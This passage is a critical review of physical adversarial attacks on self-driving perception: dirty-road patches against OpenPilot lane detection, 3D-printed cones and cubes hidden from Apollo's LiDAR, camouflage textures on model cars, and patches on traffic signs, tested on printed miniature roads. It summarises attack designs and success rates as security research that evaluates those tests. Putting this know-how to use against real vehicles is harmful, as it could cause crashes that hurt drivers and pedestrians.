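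Few small testbeds aim for this degree of similitude, because their builders usually have other purposes. The review *Simulation to Reality* (2025) lists uses such as driving in convoy, communication between vehicles and motion planning. Mokhtarian and colleagues compared 23 testbeds, and the online table had grown to more than 25 by the time of *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (Xu, Betz and colleagues, 2025). The choice of scale often depends on what the car has to carry. F1TENTH, a racing platform, uses 1:10 cars that weigh more than 3 kilograms and have room for a powerful onboard computer. The Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab in Germany uses 1:18 cars and keeps their main computers off the vehicles to save weight.

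According to Mokhtarian and colleagues, the agents in these testbeds often lack realistic dynamics. Their models seldom reproduce changing loads, worn tyres or different suspension settings, and the testbed floors have no gradients or wet patches. These omissions don't matter in a patch test with a fixed camera, but in a closed-loop test they affect all of the car's movement after the first wrong detection.

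## Printed miniature roads viewed by a fixed camera

Tests with a fixed camera leave out the vehicle's tyres, mass and speed. They can still check whether a pattern that misleads the software on a screen also misleads it once printed and filmed. Two 2021 studies tried to answer this with paper roads. Sato and colleagues laid a dirty-looking patch on a printed lane, and Cao and colleagues placed a 3D-printed traffic cone on one.

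### The dirty road patch on paper

Sato and colleagues printed a high-resolution overhead image of a real road on sheets of ledger paper (28 by 43 centimetres) and joined the sheets into a long straight lane. They printed the patch on an office laser printer and placed it on the lane. The camera, an EON, is the official OpenPilot dashcam. They mounted it on a tripod to match its position in a Toyota RAV4 on a standard highway lane, scaled down to 1:12. The images therefore went through the same kind of lens, sensor and software as in a car.

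At full size, the patch would measure 4.8 by 12 metres, 1.2 metres wider than the lane, so it would cover the painted lines. The researchers redrew the lines on the patch in their original places and kept the dirty pattern darker than the lines. A person looking at the paper road could still see a straight lane.

Since the camera could not drift sideways, the team measured the steering angle that OpenPilot requested. While designing the patch, they had generated a series of artificial camera images and calculated the steering angle for each. They compared the measured angle with the one calculated for the image that matched the tripod's position relative to the patch. The calculated angle was 23.4° to the left and the measured angle was 24.5°, a difference of 4.7%. On the paper road without the patch, the detected lines matched the printed ones and OpenPilot requested 0.9° to the right.

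The benign control shows that the network can treat joined sheets of paper as a road, but it does not separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of laying any extra sheet on the lane. A plain grey patch with the same redrawn lines would have done that. Paper edges alone are unlikely to have produced 24° of steering in the intended direction, so close to the designed value, but the experiment does not show how much they contributed.

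The printer correction also helps to explain why the two angles agree so well, because the team had adjusted the patch's greys to match how this dashcam recorded printed greys. The team argues that an attacker could do the same on the target road. The miniature test therefore shows that a calibrated print works with the camera used to calibrate it. A worn patch, a different camera or a skipped calibration could give a different angle.

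### Twelve lighting conditions and 45 positions

For the lighting test, the researchers combined two studio lamps with four settings each, the ceiling light, and an east-facing window with blinds. They worked between 2 and 3 pm on sunny summer days and measured the light ten times per condition with a phone app. They used the same printed patch throughout.

In the ten brightest conditions, from 252 to 1,210 lux, the requested angle stayed between 23.9° and 24.5° to the left. Switching off one studio lamp, so that more of the light came from one side, made almost no difference. The angle fell only when all the lamps were off, to 20.7° at 160 lux and, with the blinds closed, to 20.2° at 15 lux.

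Much of this stability comes from the dashcam's automatic exposure. Sato and colleagues noticed that the images looked similar in all but the two darkest conditions, so the network received nearly the same brightness ten times. Schack and colleagues, by contrast, fixed their camera's exposure, and their printed patch failed in bright light. The road patch result is good evidence for cameras that adjust their exposure in moderate light. It provides little evidence about a patch half in sun and half in shade, because a single exposure cannot suit both halves.

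The team then moved the tripod to 45 positions under 471 lux, combining five distances, equivalent to 5 to 9 metres from the patch, with nine sideways offsets that reached almost to both edges of the lane. The study's text gives angles of 23.4° to 26.0° to the left, while its table gives 23.2° to 26.1°. The difference is trivial, and the angle was never close to that of the bare road.

The lowest readings came from the right side of the lane at the nearest distance. Sato and colleagues expected this because they designed the patch for a car that starts 7 metres away and drifts left, so the car should not be on the right at 5 metres. Their digital tests also gave the lowest success rate, 88%, for cars that started furthest to the right. The paper road reproduced both the attack's overall strength and part of its spatial pattern. This is better evidence for the miniature than one matching angle.

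All 57 readings came from one printed patch on one stretch of road, and the study compares them with the single benign reading of 0.9°. A control for each lighting level would have been useful at 15 lux, where a lane detector might make errors without any attack. The researchers also filmed the dashcam while moving it by hand, with and without the patch, and the detected lane kept bending left when the patch was present. These films cover more viewpoints, but the steering output still did not affect the camera's movement.

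### Why one large steering angle is not a lane departure

The readings show OpenPilot's target steering angle, which a car can reach only gradually. With a limit of 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, the steering takes 0.98 seconds to turn 24.5°. At 29 metres per second, the speed in the study's highway simulation, the car travels 28 metres in that time.

A 12-metre patch is too short for the car to reach the 24.5° steering angle measured on paper. The car takes about 0.66 seconds to cover the 19 metres from its starting point, 7 metres before the patch, to the far end of the patch. The steering could turn by at most 16° in that time, even if every frame misled the network completely. A smaller angle may still push the car over the line.

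Patch length mattered in the digital tests, which used 80 scenarios built from recorded drives. Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car drifted far enough to touch a lane line within 2.5 seconds. The printed patch had the shortest of the four lengths they compared.

| Test | Full-size patch length | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, on recorded drives | 12 m | Car reaches the lane line in time | 66% |
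| Digital, on recorded drives | 18 m | Car reaches the lane line in time | 83% |
| Digital, on recorded drives | 24 m | Car reaches the lane line in time | 91% |
| Digital, on recorded drives | 36 m | Car reaches the lane line in time | 100% |
| Printed at 1:12 | 12 m | Steering angle requested by OpenPilot | 24.5° left |
| Simulator, closed loop | 70 m | Car hits a barrier or a truck | 100% |

About a third of the 12-metre patches failed in digital tests, so the paper test cannot support the 100% success rate of the longer patches. It also cannot support the simulator's collision rate, because the simulator's patch was almost six times as long. A 36-metre patch at 1:12 scale would have needed three metres of printed paper, which fits in most laboratories, but a fixed camera would still not have measured how the drift builds up.

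The 45 positions fill only a little of this gap. They show that the patch pulls left from anywhere across the lane, including places a drifting car would reach. But they span just 4 metres of the approach, which a car at highway speed covers in about three camera frames. None of them is on top of the patch, where the nearest part of the pattern is out of view. A drifting car also turns slightly, which rotates the whole road in the image.

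A stationary camera may make the attack look stronger. OpenPilot's lane network receives each image together with 512 numbers carried over from the previous frame, which help steady its output. When the camera is on a tripod, the network receives the same attacked view 20 times per second, so the carried-over numbers soon reflect the attack. When a car drives toward the attack on a road, those numbers first reflect clean asphalt, and each view lasts only one frame. This could explain why the observed angle exceeded the designed one by 1.1°, although such a small difference has many other possible causes.

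Sato and colleagues designed the paper road to check lighting, the printer's colour accuracy and the camera's sensing, not to test driving. They argue that it can "sufficiently serve for the purpose" because it includes all three. They also argue that a steering angle is an equivalent measure of the attack, since a large drift consists of many large steering decisions in a row. The first argument is convincing within the range of light they tested. The second holds only if the large steering decisions continue from frame to frame, which they could not test with a camera fixed on a tripod.

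Sato, Shen and colleagues nevertheless relied on this result in a 2021 workshop paper, *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*. They wrote that the miniature had already validated the path from printed patch to lane-detection output, and on that basis they injected false outputs into a real car without laying a patch on the road. But those outputs came from the simulator, which used a much longer patch than the miniature did, and the miniature test had validated only the shorter one.

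In their conference talk, Sato and colleagues summarised the miniature result as more than 20° of steering in every lighting condition and from every position. They also said they had informed 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems, and that ten had replied and started to investigate by July 2021. The paper road gives a manufacturer fairly strong evidence that it should examine its own system, but only weak evidence of how often a car would leave its lane.

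### A full-size cube for LiDAR

Cao and colleagues had a harder manufacturing problem because their attack depends on an object's shape. They targeted Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which analyses camera and LiDAR data with separate neural networks and then merges the results by fixed rules. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so the result does not depend on the merging rules.

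Their first physical test was full-size but covered only LiDAR. The team 3D-printed an altered cube with sides of 75 centimetres, shaped roughly like a rock, and put it on a quiet road. They manually drove a vehicle around it with a Velodyne HDL-64E, a high-end LiDAR with 64 laser beams, and recorded the cube from the front and from the left. The control was a box of the same size.

The LiDAR network from Apollo 2.5 detected the box in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in one of 108. If the cube had been as easy to detect as the box, the network would have detected it in about 92 frames, so ordinary misses explain only a small part of the result. But successive frames from one drive resemble each other, so 108 frames are much weaker evidence than 108 separate approaches.

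The control is flawed because a box and a 3D-printed cube can differ in material as well as shape, and LiDAR records how strongly a surface reflects the laser. An unaltered cube from the same printer would have isolated the effect of shape. Shape is still the most likely cause, given the gap of 84 percentage points.

### The traffic cone on a paper road

After losing access to the vehicle, the team moved to the 1:6.67 model. They printed a road texture on sheets of A4 paper and set up an iPhone 8 Plus and a Velodyne VLP-16, a smaller LiDAR with 16 beams. They 3D-printed an ordinary traffic cone and an altered one, each 15 centimetres high.

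Unlike the camera image, the LiDAR data had to be scaled up, because the software is designed for a cone one metre high. The sensor reports each point as a direction and a distance, which the software converts into coordinates. The researchers multiplied all three coordinates of each cone and road point by 6.67 before passing the points to Apollo's networks. This moved each point farther from the sensor in the same direction and restored the cone's full size and distance.

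The researchers chose 20 random positions within a 6 by 6 centimetre square and placed the ordinary cone, then the altered one, at each. They had designed the altered cone to attack the camera and LiDAR networks in Apollo 5.5. They also tested whether the attack transferred to the LiDAR network from Apollo 2.5.

| | Apollo 5.5 LiDAR network | Apollo 2.5 LiDAR network (transfer attack) |
|---|---|---|
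| Ordinary cone detected | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Altered cone missed | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Altered cone missed where the ordinary cone was detected | 18 of 19 | 14 of 16 |

The last row gives the fairest measure, because it leaves out positions where the system fails anyway. In the transfer attack, three of the 17 apparent successes came from positions where the ordinary cone also went undetected. With the Apollo 5.5 network, the system missed the ordinary cone at one position but detected the altered one there. Chance affects single readings, and 20 positions leave a wide margin of uncertainty, but the difference between the two cones is too large to be due to chance.

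The transfer test changed only the LiDAR network. The camera network was still the one the researchers had designed the cone for, and both LiDAR networks came from the same developer. The result shows that the shape did not depend on one exact version of Apollo's LiDAR software, but not that the cone would work on an unknown car.

### How far the cone result reaches

The 6 by 6 centimetre square represents 40 by 40 centimetres of road, between 3 and 3.5 metres from the sensors. A car at 30 km/h covers 40 centimetres in about a twentieth of a second. The 20 positions therefore vary a single view only slightly. They test whether the attack tolerates slight misplacement, but they do not reproduce a car's approach.

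The distance is also too short to test whether a car at normal driving speed would detect the cone in time to stop. In their digital tests, Cao and colleagues usually placed objects 7 metres ahead because, by their figures, this is the braking distance at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). They treat it as the shortest distance at which a car must detect an obstacle in normal driving. A car at that speed cannot stop within 3 metres. The miniature setup would leave enough braking distance only for a car moving at about 26 km/h or less.

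The digital tests covered 5 to 35 metres, and the altered cone succeeded more than 95% of the time in each of three distance ranges. The two experiments together do not show that a real printed cone would work at 35 metres unless printing and real sensors affect the attack equally at every distance, which is doubtful for LiDAR. The VLP-16's beams are 2° apart, so it places nine or ten rows of points on a one-metre cone 3 metres away, about four at 7 metres and at most one at 35 metres. Fewer points could make the altered cone easier to miss, but they would do the same for the ordinary cone.

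The team chose the near square because the system detected the ordinary cone most reliably there, so poor detection of this benign control farther away may have limited the distance. Lack of space was probably not the reason, since 35 metres shrinks to 5.25 metres at 1:6.67 scale, which many laboratories could accommodate.

The researchers computed the cone's shape using the image and LiDAR points of the miniature scene as the background, which further limits the result. The experiment shows that a cone designed for this paper road still works after it is 3D printed and captured by two real sensors. They did not test a cone designed for a real street on the paper road.

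It is also unclear what the LiDAR measured. In the digital tests, the attack moved each vertex of the cone's mesh by about 3.3 centimetres on average. At 1:6.67 scale, that is about 5 millimetres, far less than the sensor's typical distance error of about 3 centimetres. The published counts combine both sensors, so readers cannot tell whether the altered shape or the noise hid the cone from the LiDAR network. Separate camera and LiDAR counts for both cones would help.

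A randomly dented cone would have been another useful control. In the digital tests, Cao and colleagues shifted the surface points at random by a similar average distance, and only 8% of these cones escaped detection, compared with 100% of the computed ones. Damage alone therefore seldom hides a cone in clean, simulated data. Randomly dented cones might have escaped detection more often in the noisier data from the paper road, but testing an ordinary cone can't show whether they would have.

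Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the complete attack on a real automated vehicle, citing cost and safety. They tested the closed loop in a simulator, where Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary one in none. As with the road patch, the physical tests covered making the object and sensing it from a few views, while the vehicle's driving was tested only in simulation.

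The team could have tested the model scale directly by making a 1:6.67 copy of the full-size cube, 11 centimetres wide, and comparing the detection rates of the two. Instead, the object, the LiDAR and the software version all changed between the two experiments. The results agree, which suggests that altered shapes can hide objects from real LiDAR at both sizes, but they do not show how much error scaling introduces.

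### Later miniature roads

Some follow-up work on lane centring dropped printing. In 2022, Cao, Guo and colleagues, in *Remote Adversarial Attack on Automated Lane Centering*, moved the patch from the road to the back of a van driving ahead of the victim car. They demonstrated the attack on OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator, where the victim car left its lane. The simulation shows drift accumulating as the car moves, which a fixed camera cannot show, but it involved no printed patch or real camera.

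Sato and Chen (2021), two of the road patch researchers, found good reason to distrust tests on single images. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, they attacked four types of lane detector with digital patches 36 metres long, first on still images and then in simulated drives with OpenPilot's steering controller. The detector that scored as most robust on the images was the least robust in the drives.

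The usual image score counts a detected point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line. Sato and Chen point out that a line detected too far to one side can score badly and still keep the car straight, provided it runs parallel to the true line. The steering angle from the paper road is a better measure than image accuracy because the controller has already turned the detected lines into a command, but it still describes only one moment.

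An attack on depth estimation networks, which estimate the distance to everything in a single camera image, also used printed roads. In *Beware of Road Markings* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues found that these networks rely heavily on the road surface near an object to estimate its distance. They therefore disguised a patch as a road marking and placed it between the camera and the obstacle, so that the obstacle seemed farther away. The patch is not attached to a car or pedestrian, and it can affect whatever appears behind it.

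Their physical test was much smaller than the earlier ones, at about 1:50. It used a printed lane 7 centimetres wide, a printed patch 6 centimetres long and a model car. They measured the attack by the relative increase in estimated depth,

ξ = (*D*′ − *D*)/*D*,

where *D* is the sum of the depth estimates over all the obstacle's pixels without the patch, and *D*′ is the same sum with it. A value of 1 means that the estimated distance has doubled. The printed patch worked in every frame and reached an average of 1.088 against a network called Mono2. In digital tests with cars, the same network's value was 1.868. For a car 12 metres away, these values correspond to apparent distances of about 25 and 34 metres.

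Printing may not be the only cause of the difference, because the patches also differed in other ways. The printed patch represented 3 metres of road, while the digital ones covered about 4.5 metres. Liu and colleagues also computed the printed patch with a different optimisation method and added black stripes to make it easier to print and paste. A digital test of the same striped patch would have shown how much of the effect the printer and camera removed.

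The model car was also slightly too small for its road. Liu and colleagues based it on a Toyota Land Cruiser 4.95 metres long, which should measure 9.9 centimetres at 1:50, but the model measured 8.7 centimetres, a scale of about 1:57. Depth networks probably use an object's size to estimate its distance, so the error could affect each estimate. It should matter less for the ratio, because the same car stood on the road with and without the patch.

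At 1:50, raising the lens by one centimetre is equivalent to raising a full-scale camera by half a metre, and defocus is more severe than at 1:12. The camera's range of movement was 6 centimetres, equivalent to 3 metres. The test also lacked an important control, a blank marking the same size as the computed pattern. If the network depends on the road in front of the car, covering that road with any printed rectangle might change its estimate, so the control is needed to show how much of the doubled distance came from the pattern itself.

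The printed test therefore shows that one patch can shift one network's estimates in a small model scene. This result does not extend to other networks, since the patches barely transferred even in the digital tests. Liu and colleagues describe the printed test briefly, after a much larger digital evaluation, and explain that such physical simulations are common because test environments are limited. By then, printed roads had become an accepted final check, with far fewer measurements than Sato and colleagues had made.

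*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* made better use of the method, placing it between simulation and tests with a real car. The researchers simulated missing a left turn, driving into oncoming traffic and leaving the road. They then used the model road for the oncoming-traffic case and a real car for leaving the road. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a head-on approach is especially hard to stage safely at full size.

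The researchers tested the OpenPilot device on the model road without a vehicle. The test could show whether OpenPilot treated a bright stripe as a lane line, but not whether a car would have had time to leave its lane. Because the attack used light, the test did not measure the effect of printed patterns.

The tests on the model road and with the real car covered different dangers, so their results cannot be compared directly. The other studies with paper roads also lack a direct comparison. Sato and colleagues put no patch in front of their real car, Cao and colleagues changed from a cube to a cone, and Liu and colleagues ran no full-size test. None of the four teams measured the same attack in the same scene at both sizes, so the error caused by the miniature itself remains unknown.

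## Model cars covered in printed patterns

Researchers can also put the pattern on the object the camera has to recognise. In adversarial vehicle camouflage, a computed pattern covers most of a car's body so that a detector misses the car from every side. A patch on one door works only while the camera can see that door. Most physical tests of camouflage are static and use photographs of a toy or display car.

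Researchers use model cars largely to save money. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA* ("full-coverage camouflage attack"), cite limited funds as a reason for using a toy car. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) puts the price of a full-colour vinyl wrap for a real vehicle at $2,000 or more, and comparing six patterns would require six wraps.

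### From a 3D model to stickers

The attacker computes the texture on a 3D computer model of a car, usually set in scenes from the CARLA simulator. The software can apply the texture to the car in two ways, and the choice affects how researchers later cover the physical model.

A UV map is a flat image in which each area corresponds to a part of the car's body. Researchers print the map, cut out the pieces and stick each one on the matching part of the model, leaving the tyres, windows and lights uncovered.

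Other attacks, including *ACTIVE* (2023) and the earlier DTA, repeat a single square pattern over the whole car. For a physical test, researchers enlarge the square, print many copies and cover the model with them. The copies may not land where the software projected them, so the printed car can differ from the computed one. A weak result for a repeated pattern may therefore come partly from how the researchers applied it.

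A UV map still leaves some error, because a curved panel cannot lie flat without stretching. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) adjusted their map point by point to reduce this distortion, then tested the printed texture on a model car. According to Guesmi and colleagues, some earlier researchers printed a picture of the whole rendered car and cut the texture out of it. The picture shows each panel from only one angle, so the cut-out has the wrong shape for a curved surface.

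### Two tests at 1:12

Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, printed their own camouflage pattern and four older ones (FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and DAS, which covers only part of the body). They stuck each pattern on a 1:12 model of the Audi E-Tron and left a sixth model unpainted as a control. They photographed each car 432 times with a phone on an asphalt road and in an open square, at noon, in the afternoon and at night. They took another 120 photographs of each car on an imitation road on a desk, in fog from a smoke machine.

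They scored the detector by its average precision for cars, from 0 to 1, so lower scores again mean stronger attacks. A detection counts only if the area shared by the detected box and the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. YOLOv3, which they had used to compute their pattern, scored 0.770 on the unpainted car, 0.756 with DAS, 0.493 with FCA, 0.339 with DTA, 0.231 with ACTIVE and 0.195 with RAUCA.

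RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE is small and did not hold in all conditions. The two tied at noon, and both ACTIVE and DTA beat RAUCA in fog. YOLOv3 also detected the DAS car more reliably than the unpainted one in fog (0.793 versus 0.721). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not keep the fog's density constant, which may explain these reversals.

Later that year, the same team extended the work in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024). They photographed seven cars in sunlight, shadow and darkness, from two distances and four heights, taking 576 photographs of each car and 4,032 in total. They list eight directions around the car in their appendix, but the total requires 24, which also fits the stated spacing of 15°.

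This time they used six detectors. They had computed their patterns on YOLOv3, so the results on the other five come from transfer attacks. The average score was 0.924 for the unpainted car, 0.905 with DAS, 0.744 with FCA, 0.667 with DTA, 0.497 with ACTIVE, 0.477 with the original RAUCA and 0.448 with the improved RAUCA. On Faster R-CNN, a common detector, the improved RAUCA and ACTIVE scored almost the same, 0.471 and 0.472.

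The two studies differ on whether the patterns work better on model cars or in simulation. In the first, every pattern except DAS was stronger on the printed cars than in the simulator. Against RAUCA, for example, YOLOv3 scored 0.304 in the simulator and 0.195 in the photographs. The team attributes this to its choice of camera positions. In the second, the improved pattern was much weaker in print, with an average score of 0.448 compared with 0.082 in simulation.

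ACTIVE allows a more direct comparison because the team used its published texture at the same scale in both studies. YOLOv3's score against ACTIVE rose from 0.231 in the first study to 0.427 in the second, a larger difference than the gap between ACTIVE and either version of RAUCA in either study. The places, lighting and camera angles affected the score more than the choice between the best patterns did.

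### Camera distance and height

Zhou and colleagues give camera distances of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres in the first study, and 5 and 10 in the second. At 1:12 scale, these represent 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 metres. With a tyre friction coefficient of 0.7 and no reaction time, a car can stop within 1.8 metres only from about 18 km/h or less. Taken literally, these distances mean the photographs represent a camera's view during parking.

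The distances are also hard to reconcile with pictures of a whole car. A real E-Tron is about 4.9 metres long, so the 1:12 model is about 41 centimetres long. A phone camera with a 75° field of view captures a width of only about 8 centimetres from 5 centimetres away, and 23 centimetres from 15. The researchers may have measured from some other point, or the units may be wrong. In the first study's simulations, the camera stood 5, 10, 15 or 20 metres from the car, and the shortest of these distances is equivalent to 42 centimetres at 1:12. The scores cannot be matched to any distance on a real road until this discrepancy is resolved.

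The camera angles in the second study were 0°, 30°, 45° and 60° above the horizontal, so three quarters of the photographs show the car from well above. This is a further problem because a dashcam films a car 10 metres ahead from within a few degrees of level.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of camera height in simulation. With the ACTIVE pattern on the car, YOLOv3 scored 0.65 from level, 0.19 from 30° and zero from 45° and 60°. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to uncovered parts such as tyres, which are strong cues and are easier to see from the side. The average over the four heights is 0.21, less than a third of the level score, which matters most to another driver. Even on an ordinary car, the detector scored only 0.45 from 60°.

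They then printed their camouflage for a 1:24 E-Tron and photographed it from three heights and at three distances. They published the physical scores only as a graph. The scores followed the same trend, but the printed attack was weaker than the simulated one. Detection became less reliable as the camera moved away. The researchers suggest that the detector works less well at long range, so the pattern may not account for the whole drop.

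### The same textures on other models

Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, used 1:24 models of an Audi Q5. Their method, FPA, favours colours that a printer can reproduce. They printed an FPA pattern and four older patterns on an HP colour printer, glued them to the models, and took 100 photographs per pattern at three distances in three settings. With the FPA pattern, SSD scored 0.263, YOLOv5 0.442, Faster R-CNN 0.529 and DETR 0.315. All four detectors scored at least 0.930 on an unaltered control model.

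Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with 144 photographs of a toy car from eight directions. All three teams tried Faster R-CNN, so the same textures can be compared across three sets of models. The figures for the toy car are the share of correct detections, which differs slightly from the average precision in the other columns.

| Pattern | Toy car (2021) | 1:12 Audi E-Tron (2024) | 1:24 Audi Q5 (2024) |
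|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.889 | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| FCA | 0.243 | 0.745 | 0.874 |
| DTA | not tested | 0.646 | 0.912 |
| ACTIVE | not tested | 0.472 | 0.891 |
| RAUCA, original | not tested | 0.436 | 0.758 |
| RAUCA, improved | not tested | 0.471 | not tested |
| FPA | not tested | not tested | 0.529 |

FCA appears strong in its creators' own test but weak on the Q5. DTA beat FCA on the E-Tron but did worse than FCA on the Q5. One likely cause is the detector, because Li and colleagues used a version of Faster R-CNN trained on a different set of photographs. Another is the fit, since the RAUCA map was made for an E-Tron and its pieces would not match a Q5 exactly. The teams also chose their own cameras, settings and methods of attaching the paper.

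These differences make the absolute scores almost useless for predicting what would happen to a real car. Rankings within one study are more reliable because the researchers test every pattern the same way. Even so, a new pattern may have an advantage if its inventors designed the test.

The FCA study gives mixed evidence about how well simulation predicts physical results. For three detectors, detection rates in the digital and physical tests differed by at most 10 percentage points. But YOLOv5 detected the camouflaged car in 32% of the digital images and 65% of the photographs.

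### Toy, paper and background

A detector might miss a camouflaged model car because it would not recognise the model as a car even without the camouflage. The unpainted controls largely rule this out for the Audis. They are weaker evidence for the toy car, which SSD recognised in only 78% of the photographs without camouflage.

Even if a detector scores well on the unpainted control model, it may be much less confident in that model than in a real car, so a weak disturbance could push its confidence below the detection threshold. Average precision can fail to reflect this difference. Researchers could check for it by comparing the detector's confidence in the unpainted model with its confidence in a real car of the same type, photographed from matching positions.

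The background can also reveal the scale. Zhou and colleagues put 1:12 cars on real asphalt, where a one-centimetre stone looks like a 12-centimetre cobble at that scale. Detectors are trained on whole photographs, so an odd road surface may affect how readily they detect a car. The desktop road in the fog test could avoid the oversized stones, but it introduced a different background.

Paper also differs from car paint. Glossy paint reflects the sky and nearby objects, and the reflections move across the pattern as the camera moves. For their second study, Zhou and colleagues changed the simulated surface from car paint to something like a sticker before computing the texture. The simulation then matched the model car better but a painted vehicle less well, though it may suit a vehicle with a matt vinyl wrap. Paper also wrinkles or needs cuts on surfaces that curve in two directions, and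 a one-millimetre gap on a 1:24 model represents a 2.4-centimetre gap on a full-size car.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a model car covered in a random pattern, so their tests don't show how much of the effect any busy pattern would have produced. In simulation under new weather conditions, Zhou and colleagues found that a random texture lowered the average score from 0.729 to 0.591, while the improved RAUCA lowered it to 0.084. About a fifth of RAUCA's reduction could have come from covering the car with random colours. FCA is a partial substitute for the missing random pattern, because it covers much the same panels with the same kind of print. Scores on the 1:12 cars were much lower with RAUCA than with FCA, which suggests that the particular pattern matters in print too.

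### Newer models and a full-size Audi

Model cars remained common in 2026. *R-PGA* (2026) describes a test with printed stickers on a 1:24 Audi Q5. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) replaced paper with matt plastic film on a 1:18 factory model. Its attack succeeded 66 to 73% of the time, depending on the group of detectors, which was less than in simulation. The researchers attribute the gap to differences between the CARLA scenes and the real test sites.

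*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected camouflage onto plain 3D-printed cars 18 centimetres long instead of printing the pattern. The attack worked in every test image, but the researchers considered average precision unreliable because there were so few images. Projecting the pattern also leaves ink, stickers and the fit of a pattern on separate panels untested.

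In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a real car rather than a scale model. They attacked perception models that merge images from several cameras into a top-down map of the surroundings. They computed a texture for an Audi E-Tron in the CARLA simulator, printed its UV map and stuck it on a full-size Audi. A platform with several cameras recorded 150 samples of the car from different directions and distances.

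They recorded another 150 samples with normal paint and 150 with the texture from *CNCA* (2024), a more natural-looking camouflage designed against ordinary detectors. They defined the success rate as the share of cases in which a model detected the normally painted car but not the camouflaged one. In transfer attacks, their camouflage had an average success rate of 51.18%.

This is much better evidence about real cars than any score from a toy, because the panels, distances and print size were real. But the test was static, and the researchers had to cover the car between recordings, which makes it hard to repeat the exact position and light. A wrap with a random pattern would have shown how much of the 51% depended on the computed texture.

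The full-size result does not show whether the earlier model cars were good predictors of how a real car would perform. The same four researchers wrote both RAUCA studies, but they changed the texture, the type of perception model and the measure of success for the real Audi. They could test the effect of scale fairly cheaply by printing the new UV map for a 1:12 E-Tron and photographing the model from the same 150 positions, with the distances scaled down.

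## Small robot cars facing printed signs and patches

Several teams have mounted cameras on small robot cars, run driving perception on them, and shown them altered signs, patches or false lane lines. Perception errors can change how such a car drives, but the researchers who used printed signs published only the perception model's outputs, not the car's path. The two studies that measured steering on a moving car used a phone screen and a projector.

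### Pattern or obstruction

D'Urso and colleagues trained a detector for the camera on their QCar. They photographed backgrounds with the car, pasted German traffic signs into them and reproduced the lens's distortion. The detector was thus trained on images like those it would later receive, which removes a common objection to small-scale tests. They computed the patches on a medium-sized version of the detector, YOLOv5m, and ran a much smaller version, YOLOv5n, on the car.

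The patches look more like ordinary pictures than like noise. To make each one, a program started with an image generator's picture of a peacock, a dog or a bear, then adjusted the generator's input until the picture lowered the detector's confidence. The team also used plain white and black squares as baselines for the effect of covering part of the sign. They printed each patch and square in three sizes, stuck it in three places on a printed stop sign, and placed the sign at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres. This produced 225 static recordings of patched signs, almost an hour in total.

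The table gives the detector's confidence in the unpatched sign and the change that each kind of patch caused, averaged over the three placements.

| Patch size and distance | Unpatched sign | White square | Black square | Three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| Medium, 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.34 |
| Large, 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
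| Large, 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| Large, 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| Large, 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At 0.30 metres, small plain squares had almost no effect, so the small patches are better evidence than the large ones that the pattern matters. A large black square had a larger effect than any optimised patch at 0.60 metres, as did a large white square at 0.90 metres.

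The comparison therefore needs baselines at every distance and in more than one colour. If the team had used only white squares, two of the three optimised patches would have appeared to work at 0.60 metres. Testing an ordinary picture of a dog from the same image generator would also have shown whether the optimisation mattered or any detailed picture would have worked as well.

Small differences in the table may be noise. Confidence in the unpatched sign was 0.71 at 0.38 metres and 0.85 at 0.45 metres, so moving the sign 7 centimetres changed the score about as much as the strongest patch did at 0.45 metres or beyond. Taking the sign down and setting it up again several times would show how much the score varies by chance, but longer recordings would not help much.

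Even the strongest patches left the average confidence at about 0.42. By default, YOLOv5 reports any detection above 0.25, so a car using that setting would still have detected the sign on average, although confidence may have been lower for some placements. D'Urso and colleagues next plan to connect the detector to the brakes and measure where the car stops.

Bi and Qu, in *Copy-paste attacks*, made stickers without optimisation by copying parts of some traffic signs, such as an arrow or the letters "ST", and stuck them on others. A model car with one camera had to classify 16 signs as forward, left, right or stop. Ten sticker designs on 16 signs, each viewed from ten positions, gave about 1,600 tests for each of four neural networks.

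The networks' accuracy fell from 91 to 43% for ResNet18, from 86 to 39% for ResNet34, from 70 to 27% for AlexNet and from 94 to 60% for a network that Bi and Qu designed themselves. Bi and Qu also reproduced an older attack that uses stickers resembling graffiti, and the four networks still classified 66 to 86% of those signs correctly. This comparison is a rough substitute for an occlusion baseline and suggests that a copied arrow lowers accuracy more than an arbitrary sticker, but Bi and Qu did not test a plain sticker of the same size.

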